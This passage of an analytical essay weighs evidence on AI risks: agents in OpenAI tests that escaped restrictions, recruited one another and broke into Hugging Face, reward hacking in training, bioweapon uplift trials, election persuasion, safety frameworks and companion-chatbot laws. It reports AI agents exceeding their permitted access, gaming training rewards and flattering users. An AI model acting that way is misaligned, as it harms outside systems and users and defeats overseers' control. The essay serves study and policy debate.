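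Some agents read the board and refused to take part, and a few tried to stop others from moving private data. But an agent that hesitated could still go ahead when another agent told it to. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded this kind of cheating, which may have made it more common.

This is the clearest success so far for defenders of capability-centred threat models. Years before any model could do so, they warned that a sufficiently capable model might escape its restrictions and attack other systems. A weaker model given the same impossible tasks would have stayed stuck. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have since said their models hacked real systems during testing, so the danger isn't limited to one company.

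Yet the break-in also depended on how OpenAI had set up and supervised the agents. The company monitored its models' written reasoning in much of its other work, but not in these tests. It later calculated that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. In late May, one team had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm, and the staff on call decided the test could continue.

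In a test that OpenAI designed afterwards, the same models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. Suppose that 10 per cent of 1,000 agents would attack an outside company under the test conditions. A 100-fold reduction would cut the average number of attackers from 100 to one, with about a 63 per cent chance of at least one. A company that runs thousands of agents would therefore still need to monitor them, even with the usual product set-up, particularly if one agent can recruit others.

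Daniel Alabi, an engineer at the University of Illinois, criticised OpenAI for assessing the model's intent only at the start. He argues in Ramesh's *When the sandbox won't hold* (2026) that a long task can create new risks as it goes on, and that a developer should reconsider whether to continue each time the model gains a new ability. Under this approach, developers would test capability and use together.

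Most of the evidence about supervision comes from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at the company and read transcripts it provided, but they didn't set out to confirm its claims, such as the one about monitoring. There was too much material for three people to review, so they relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Their evidence that the agents they were studying cooperated is strong because it includes those agents' own messages, but the exact counts are less certain.

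### Millions of attempts, few known successes

In October 2026 two flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70 per cent of websites, looked as if they might lead to the mass attack that security experts had long feared. Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell* that OpenAI said AI had found the flaws before attackers did. But defenders had little head start. Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that the first attempts to exploit the flaws came on 17 October, four days before patches were available.

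Cloudflare soon counted millions of attempts to exploit the PHP2Shell flaws, and Japanese banks went offline. But as of 22 October, German, Dutch and Japanese officials had not seen an attempt succeed, and Germany's cybersecurity agency said the flaws were harder to exploit than expected (Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*).

Four days later there was still no widespread exploitation. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* describes a researcher whose decoy servers recorded 35 successful attacks, but he had deliberately made them easy targets. The security company Palo Alto Networks withdrew its statement that an attack on a European government agency was connected to the flaws. Denis Calderone of the security company Suzu Labs distinguished between many attempts, a working attack on one server,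 and a mass attack that succeeds on many kinds of server. A capability test would mostly show whether the attack on one server works.

The first convincing reports of real victims came at the end of the month. *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) describes a campaign that the security firm Dream attributes to a Chinese group. The attackers started with about 19,000 firewalls, the devices that guard a network's connection to the internet, narrowed the list to 240, and got into 24. They made sure they could return to 22 of these, then left them alone and concentrated on the other two, which appeared to belong to an organisation affiliated with the American government.

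Dream found that the group had installed Claude Code and used two Chinese AI models, DeepSeek and Kimi, but this doesn't show how much the tools helped. The group's choice of targets reflects what it wanted. A gang seeking ransom might have used the same flaws against all 24 victims, and would have done more visible damage.

By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the alarm had been an overreaction. The answer depends on why the mass attack didn't happen. Website owners may have patched quickly enough to prevent it, or the flaws may have been too hard to exploit on a large scale. Arghire notes that many servers run outdated versions of PHP, which offers a way to check. If unpatched servers have mostly escaped attack too, patching can't be the main explanation.

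### Biological weapons

Developers have taken biological weapons more seriously than almost any other danger, but nobody has publicly reported a biological attack that depended on AI. The best evidence about the risk comes from trials that compare people who have AI with people who don't.

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic ran a trial in which participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon and experts scored them. Participants with only the internet averaged about 25 per cent, and those who also had Claude averaged about 63 per cent. The groups were small and the plans were only on paper. Anthropic couldn't rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for stronger protection, so it added filters that block dangerous answers and tightened the security around the model's weights. OpenAI took a similar precaution two months later with ChatGPT agent,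 which it warned could help novices create biological threats (Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid*).

A person with a good plan for an experiment can still fail to carry it out. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) had 153 beginners attempt, in a real laboratory, a series of tasks related to making a virus. About 5 per cent of those with AI finished the main sequence, compared with about 7 per cent of those with only the internet. The difference could easily be due to chance.

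This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that hands-on skill is a serious obstacle, but it doesn't show that AI was useless. People with AI did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. The researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. A terrorist group would have to complete several tasks in a row. If there were five, and AI made success at each 1.4 times as likely, completing all five would be about 5.4 times as likely (1.4 to the fifth power). The trial is consistent with an effect of that size and with no effect. It also tested models from mid-2025, which are far behind those of December 2026.

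In July 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that ChatGPT's safeguards had let some dangerous answers through. CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) dates the investigation to 25 July. Hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT how to make biological weapons or poisons since summer 2025, and some got step-by-step guides that OpenAI employees thought high school biology students could follow. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* adds that OpenAI had internally rated GPT-5 high-risk in summer 2025 and lowered the rating that autumn, although employees kept finding problematic answers. Executives reportedly told staff that the models shouldn't refuse too often, because refusals could block health researchers.

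"Hundreds" is roughly one in a million for a product that had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025, and some of those people were probably novelists, worried parents or people testing the chatbot. The figure also combines biological weapons with poisons, which are usually much easier to make and kill far fewer people. Still, even a handful of serious users would matter because the potential harm is so great.

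The report also weakens the argument that ChatGPT's refusals alone explain the absence of attacks. If some users got detailed instructions and still didn't attack anyone, there must be another reason. Perhaps those users never meant any harm, or perhaps they did but couldn't do the laboratory work.

### Propaganda and elections

In its early years, OpenAI worried most about influence operations, and the 2024 elections were the first large test of that concern. Countries with about half the world's population voted that year, and anyone could make a convincing fake voice or picture for a few dollars.

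In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes. Political Misinformation Is Not an AI Problem* (2024), Kapoor and Narayanan went through all 78 cases in a collection by the magazine WIRED and found that in 39 of them nobody was trying to deceive anyone. In Venezuela, for example, journalists used AI presenters to protect themselves from the government. For each of the 39 deceptive cases, they estimated that making something similar without AI, by hiring an actor or a video editor, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. One of the supposed AI videos turned out to feature a hired actor.

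AI therefore helped only a little with any single fake. A few hundred dollars is little to a political party, but it would matter to someone who wanted a different fake for each of 10,000 voters. Kapoor and Narayanan could also study only cases that journalists had noticed, which would be much less likely to include messages in private chats or ordinary-looking comments written by a chatbot.

Meta said that AI content made up less than 1 per cent of the misinformation that its fact-checkers identified around the major elections of 2024. Fact-checkers read only a small part of what people post and can't always recognise AI text, so the true share may be higher, but it would have to be many times higher for AI to be the main source of false political claims.

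AI can change people's minds under the right conditions. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin and colleagues (2025) had Americans discuss the 2024 presidential election with a chatbot that argued for one of the candidates. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, opposition voters shifted by about 10 points.

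These volunteers had agreed to a conversation about politics, but few voters have such conversations with propagandists. In a hypothetical example, one campaign gets 10,000 people to talk to its chatbot and changes one vote in 50, or 200 votes. Another gets ten million people to scroll past its posts and changes one vote in 100,000, or 100 votes. The chatbot is 2,000 times as persuasive per person but changes only twice as many votes. A persuasion test measures the effect on each person, so it is of little use for predicting the effect on an election unless someone also estimates how many people will listen.

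The operations OpenAI has caught since then mostly resemble the second campaign. *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) describes accounts, probably from China, that produced short comments and cartoons criticising American tariffs and technology policy. *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes an operation that invented American and Chinese immigrant characters to encourage an influencer who criticises the United States. That tactic could work better than posting from unknown accounts, because the influencer already has an audience.

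Both reports mention that the users asked ChatGPT to edit work reports. This suggests they were employees with managers to satisfy, who may have cared as much about the number of posts as about whether anyone believed them. Bans don't necessarily stop such operations. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that a probable Russian operation had returned after an earlier ban and was using ChatGPT to write instructions for other companies' video models.

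### What a quiet record can prove

When a predicted disaster doesn't happen, the danger may have been small, the safeguards may have worked, or too little time may have passed for it to happen. If the danger is small, developers should spend their effort elsewhere. If the safeguards are working, removing them would be a serious mistake. If it is too early to tell, the safeguards may need to become stronger as models improve.

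Years without an incident are most informative when incidents would otherwise be frequent. Dozens of national elections have taken place since convincing deepfakes became cheap to make, so if they regularly decided elections, researchers would probably have found at least one clear case by now. A few years without a serious biological attack reveal very little about whether AI has raised the risk. Suppose that, without AI, such an attack happens once every 20 years on average, and that AI either makes no difference or triples the rate. The chance of three years without an attack is about 86 per cent if AI makes no difference and 64 per cent if it triples the rate. After three such years, someone who had considered both equally likely should put the chance that AI makes no difference at about 57 per cent. Reaching 90 per cent would take about 22 years without an attack.

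The earlier argument about lead time is also a reason not to wait that long. Other observations could distinguish between the explanations much sooner. The table shows what each explanation would predict about biological weapons.

| Observation | If the danger is small | If safeguards are working | If it is too early to tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Beginners try laboratory tasks with a model that never refuses** | They do little better than with a search engine. | They do much better. | Their advantage grows with each new model. |
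| **Freely downloadable models become as capable as today's restricted ones** | Serious attempts stay rare. | Serious attempts soon increase, mostly with the downloadable models. | Serious attempts increase only after some years. |
| **Someone investigates the users whom developers have banned** | Almost all were curious or writing fiction. | Some had serious plans and gave up after the model refused. | Some had serious plans and are still working on them. |

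The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues is an early version of the first observation, and it suggests that the danger is small, at least for the models of mid-2025. Repeating the trial every year with the newest models would show whether that is changing. The second observation may soon be possible for cyberattacks, since OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to become about as capable as the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

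The third kind of evidence, on how many people would act on a dangerous request, is the hardest to get. OpenAI suspended the accounts of people who had asked for biological weapons but did not notify the authorities, according to OECD's *AI Chatbots Provide Detailed Instructions for Biological Weapons, Exposing Safety Failures* (2026). A suspended account shows only that someone asked. Without follow-up, nobody can tell how many of those people would have gone further, though there are good reasons to protect the privacy of people with harmless motives, such as a novelist doing research.

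## What safety frameworks and laws cover in 2026

By late 2026, rules covered both rare attacks and some everyday harms, but mostly in separate documents. Developers' safety frameworks and the laws on the most capable models are still based on what a model can do, while laws on companion chatbots focus on the people who talk to them. The criticism that threat models miss how people use AI therefore still largely applies to the frameworks that can delay a model's release, but much less to the rules as a whole.

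### How persuasion left OpenAI's framework and came back

In April 2025, OpenAI stopped testing its models for persuasion before releasing them. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company would instead rely on its rules for how models behave, limits on the use of its tools in political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* quotes OpenAI's argument that many of the problems needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level".

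*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) collected reactions to the decision on persuasion. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at several think tanks, said the decision ignored context, because persuasion could be far more dangerous to children or to people who know little about AI. An anonymous safety researcher thought it was reasonable, since persuasion is hard to test before release and more ambiguous than help with a biological weapon. The two views are closer than they seem, because the skill that lets a chatbot talk someone out of a conspiracy theory could also let it talk someone else into one. A persuasion score is therefore a poor guide to harm without some knowledge of the audience.

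Thirteen months later, OpenAI (2026) returned manipulation to one of its risk lists when it announced its Frontier Governance Framework for regulators. The framework covers "harmful manipulation", which OpenAI defines as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, with influence operations and election interference as examples.

OpenAI's new entry on manipulation doesn't estimate how likely or severe the harm would be, or describe three tiers of capability, as the document does for the other three dangers. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. The European code of practice calls for measurable tiers for every risk a developer identifies. The published framework is only a summary, so OpenAI may have told European regulators more, but it hasn't told the public what level of manipulative ability would delay a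 release.

### Google and Anthropic

Google added manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025. The current version, *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), sets a threshold for models that could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations and so add to expected harm on a severe scale. Google calls this threshold exploratory. It recommends only moderately strict security for the weights of such a model, because the harm would come more slowly than from other dangers and society could defend itself. In April 2026 Google introduced lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. These apply to weapons and to AI systems that might undermine human control, but so far not to manipulation.

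Anthropic, like OpenAI, has two frameworks. The voluntary one, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has no threshold for manipulation and leaves non-catastrophic harms to the company's usage policy and research on society. The other, the Frontier Compliance Framework, exists to satisfy regulators. When Anthropic announced it in December 2025, the company's summary of the risks didn't mention manipulation, but by July 2026 Anthropic was listing manipulation among them.

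One threshold in Anthropic's voluntary policy depends on use. It applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate ability to pursue goals and deceive. A model that helps to train its successor inside an AI company might qualify, while the same model writing birthday cards would not. Anthropic heads the column "Capability or usage threshold", which is close to what the people who want to model the whole path have asked for. But the threshold covers only use by AI companies and, later, governments, so a teenager's reliance on a chatbot doesn't count.

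METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frameworks of twelve companies. Biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research are the most common threat models. Only Google and the chipmaker NVIDIA list manipulation or persuasion, and none of the twelve lists emotional dependence. The framework of Cohere, a Canadian company, does cover more ordinary harms, including illegal discrimination and insecure code.

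### Manipulation without a manipulator

Adding manipulation to a framework doesn't cover most of the harm that companion chatbots do. Suppose that Anna, Ben and Carla each talk to a chatbot for hours every night. A foreign propaganda agency runs Anna's and uses her trust to persuade her not to vote. The company that makes Ben's chatbot designed it to sound hurt whenever he says goodbye. Carla's is an ordinary chatbot that learned to flatter because users gave flattering answers a thumbs-up.

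OpenAI and Google are thinking of cases like Anna's, repeated across thousands of voters. Ben's company is manipulating him in the everyday sense, but Google classes manipulation as misuse, meaning that somebody else exploits its model to cause harm. A developer's own design choices don't fit that category well. Nobody is manipulating Carla, so a persuasion test could miss her problem. A better test would measure how many hours she spends with the chatbot and whether she still sees her friends.

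### Laws for catastrophes and laws for companions

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call this kind of harm "emergent social phenomena". The term covers significant harm that arises between people and AI systems without misuse or malfunction, such as addiction, AI-related psychosis and the encouragement of self-harm. They found the category absent from California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and rated it "partially included" in the European code and in company policies. The rating for company policies covers seven companies together, so it doesn't show which of them do better.

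SB 53 excludes these harms by definition. Like OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, it counts only single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. If a chatbot contributed to 200 separate suicides in a year, none would qualify. The law also makes the capability-centred approach a legal requirement by having developers set thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The RAISE Act, which New York's governor signed in December 2025, has a similar aim.

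The European code is broader, requiring developers who sign it to always consider four risks: weapons such as biological ones, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) notes that they must also follow a set process to find other risks, and should include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. Developers could add emotional dependence through this process, but the decision is theirs. They must still define risk tiers in terms of capabilities, and may also include propensities. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the EU's AI Act.

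California covered companion chatbots in a separate law, SB 243, which took effect in January 2026. Operators must disclose that a chatbot is an AI if users might otherwise be misled, and must have a procedure for conversations about suicide that includes referral to a crisis service. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must suggest a break at least every three hours. Even a single person injured by a violation can sue. New York has had a comparable law since November 2025, which requires reminding adults as well as minors that they are not talking to a human.

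These laws start from a setting and a vulnerable person, as a use-centred threat model would, although SB 243 still defines a companion chatbot partly by its ability to meet someone's social needs. But they mostly deal with dependence when it is most dangerous. Someone who talks to a chatbot for two and a half hours every night spends more than 17 hours a week with it and may never see a reminder that appears after three hours. California's legislators also removed a provision against unpredictable rewards that encourage people to keep using a chatbot. That provision would have come closest to regulating the business model.

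The table sets the main documents side by side.

| Document | Deliberate manipulation | Dependence that nobody intended |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI's Preparedness Framework** | Dropped in April 2025 | No |
| **OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework** | Yes, without tiers | No |
| **Google's Frontier Safety Framework** | Yes, with an exploratory threshold | No |
| **Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy** | No threshold | No |
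| **Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework** | Yes | Not among its listed risks |
| **SB 53 and the RAISE Act** | Not a named category | No |
| **European code of practice** | Yes, always | Only if the developer identifies it as a systemic risk |
| **SB 243 and New York's companion law** | Not the main aim | In part, through reminders and suicide procedures |

### Whether separate rules are enough

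There are good reasons to keep the two kinds of law separate. SB 53 applies only to developers of very large models, and its heaviest duties apply only to those with high revenues. SB 243 covers a small company that builds a harmful companion app on someone else's model. It would also be odd to negotiate a suicide-prevention procedure in the same document as the security of model weights. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed a US federal law on catastrophic risks. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* lists the proposal's four categories as biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated AI research. Leaving out manipulation is defensible if another law covers it.

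These documents leave out some harms. The clearest example is homework, where students who rely on AI may gradually lose skills. Brundage and colleagues exclude this kind of loss from their proposed audits so that auditors can concentrate on harms directly linked to something a company did or failed to do, though they don't object to studying it in other ways. But if even a proposal that covers addiction to chatbots excludes lost skills, schools will probably have to handle the problem with little help from AI regulation.

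Another gap is that companies' rules for when to reassess a model depend on gains in ability. After releasing a model, Google repeats its full assessment of dangerous capabilities if a later version has meaningful new abilities or performs materially better, and the change could undermine the case that the model is safe. Anthropic publishes an extra risk analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. Neither rule would clearly have applied to the update that made GPT-4o flatter users or to X's image-editing button, because neither change was mainly a gain in ability. Google does say it may revise its safety arguments based on what it learns from monitoring after release.

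Brundage and colleagues use the term "configuration drift" for cases where a company changes a system's instructions, filters, memory or tools after an auditor has approved it, so the approval no longer applies to the product. They want audit findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them stop being true, with continuous monitoring of whatever changes fastest. They include shifts in user behaviour among the changes that matter.

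Frameworks are also weak at finding dangers that nobody has listed yet. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Total scores ranged from 8 to 34 per cent, and most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for unknown risks. The scores are harsh partly because the criteria are demanding and come from earlier work by one of the co-authors. They also measure written promises, not what companies do, and several frameworks have changed since. A fixed list of categories would not have helped anyone notice sooner that chatbots were reinforcing users' delusions.

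California's law may discourage companies from listing more risks in their safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues explain that the state can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. A company that makes no commitments about emotional dependence can't be fined for breaking them.

### Reading conversations in bulk

Developers know more about use than their frameworks suggest. Anthropic built a tool called Clio to find patterns in conversations without having employees read them, and used it for its study of emotional conversations. Suppose a man asks Claude whether his wife is lying to him. Clio handles the conversation in four steps:

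1. A model reads it and notes a few features, such as the topic, the language and the number of messages, while leaving out names and other private details.
2. Software turns the description of the topic into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups it with similar ones.
3. A model reads a sample from each group and writes a title and summary, perhaps "Advice about trust in a marriage".
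4. The model arranges the groups into broader categories that an analyst can browse.

Clio discards groups that contain too few people, and a further check removes summaries that might identify someone. In a test on artificial conversations with known topics, Clio recovered the mix of topics with 94 per cent accuracy. It can also reveal harm that no single conversation shows. Anthropic used it to find a network of accounts producing search-engine spam, although no individual conversation broke the company's rules.

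The most relevant study for this debate is *Who's in Charge?* (2026), by Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. The study used similar automated methods to search about 1.5 million Claude conversations from December 2025 for three ways a chatbot might weaken someone's control over their own life: distorting their picture of reality, replacing their values with its own judgements, or leading them to act against those values. In a typical case of the first kind, Claude confirms a user's far-fetched suspicion.

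| Severe potential for | Rate |
|---|---|
| **Distorted beliefs about reality** | About 1 in 1,300 conversations |
| **Distorted value judgements** | About 1 in 2,100 |
| **Actions against the user's own values** | About 1 in 6,000 |

Milder versions were much more common, occurring in around one conversation in 50 to 70. A chatbot with the same rate of severe reality distortion and 100 million conversations a day would have about 77,000 severe cases a day.

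Most of these cases are conversations in which harm seemed likely but wasn't confirmed. They are called "potential" because a transcript rarely shows what someone did afterward. A few users came back to say they had sent a message Claude wrote for them and regretted it. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, the problem became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers couldn't tell whether the models, the users or the kind of person who leaves ratings had changed.

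Users rated the potentially disempowering conversations more favourably than others, much as they had liked the flattering version of GPT-4o.

### Tests before release

OpenAI now tests for emotional reliance before releasing a model, and has published results in its system cards since GPT-5.1 in November 2025. The tests present the model with difficult conversations and score whether its reply encourages an unhealthy attachment. They can't show whether a person who received a thousand acceptable replies would come to depend on the model.

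Longer tests come closer to how people actually use chatbots. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, the study that found four chatbots validating users so often, had a language model play the user over several messages. Most of the human-like behaviours it tracked appeared only after more than one exchange, so a single-question test would have missed them. The researchers then had 1,101 people talk to a chatbot to check that the tracked behaviours made it seem more human.

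Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reported that Google, which had added manipulation to its framework, had also developed evaluations with human participants. In Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India discussed public policy, money or health with a model. The results differed between topics and between countries. How often the model used manipulative tactics didn't consistently predict how well it changed people's beliefs or behaviour. A developer that only counted these tactics in transcripts could therefore be wrong about which of two models was more effective at manipulating people.

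Even a trial of that size is small compared with the number of users. If a chatbot seriously harmed one person in 10,000, a trial with 10,000 people would have only about a 63 per cent chance of including even one case, and the researchers might well attribute a single case to chance. A 95 per cent chance would require about 30,000 people. It would also be unethical to recruit suicidal teenagers to find out whether a new model makes them worse. Trials are better suited to common, mild effects, such as an extra half hour of use a day, while finding rare effects requires monitoring after release.

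### What nobody outside can check

Clio protects privacy by discarding small groups of conversations, so it may miss the rarest and worst harms. If seven people in a sample develop the same delusion, Clio may merge their conversations into a broader category or drop them. Following individuals for months would reveal much more about dependence, but it would require a company to keep something like a psychological record of each user.

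Companies also decide what to publish. Anthropic released unfavorable findings about disempowerment, but no frontier law required it to, and a rival with worse figures could withhold them. California's SB 243 makes a modest start by requiring operators, from July 2027, to report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. The state will publish the data. The figures will be hard to interpret, since a rise could mean more distress or better detection, and they won't cover people who become isolated without mentioning suicide.

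None of these measures covers someone who downloads an open model and runs it at home. SB 243 can apply to a company that offers a companion app built on such a model. But if a lonely person sets one up privately, there is no operator to suggest a break and no log for a tool like Clio to analyze.
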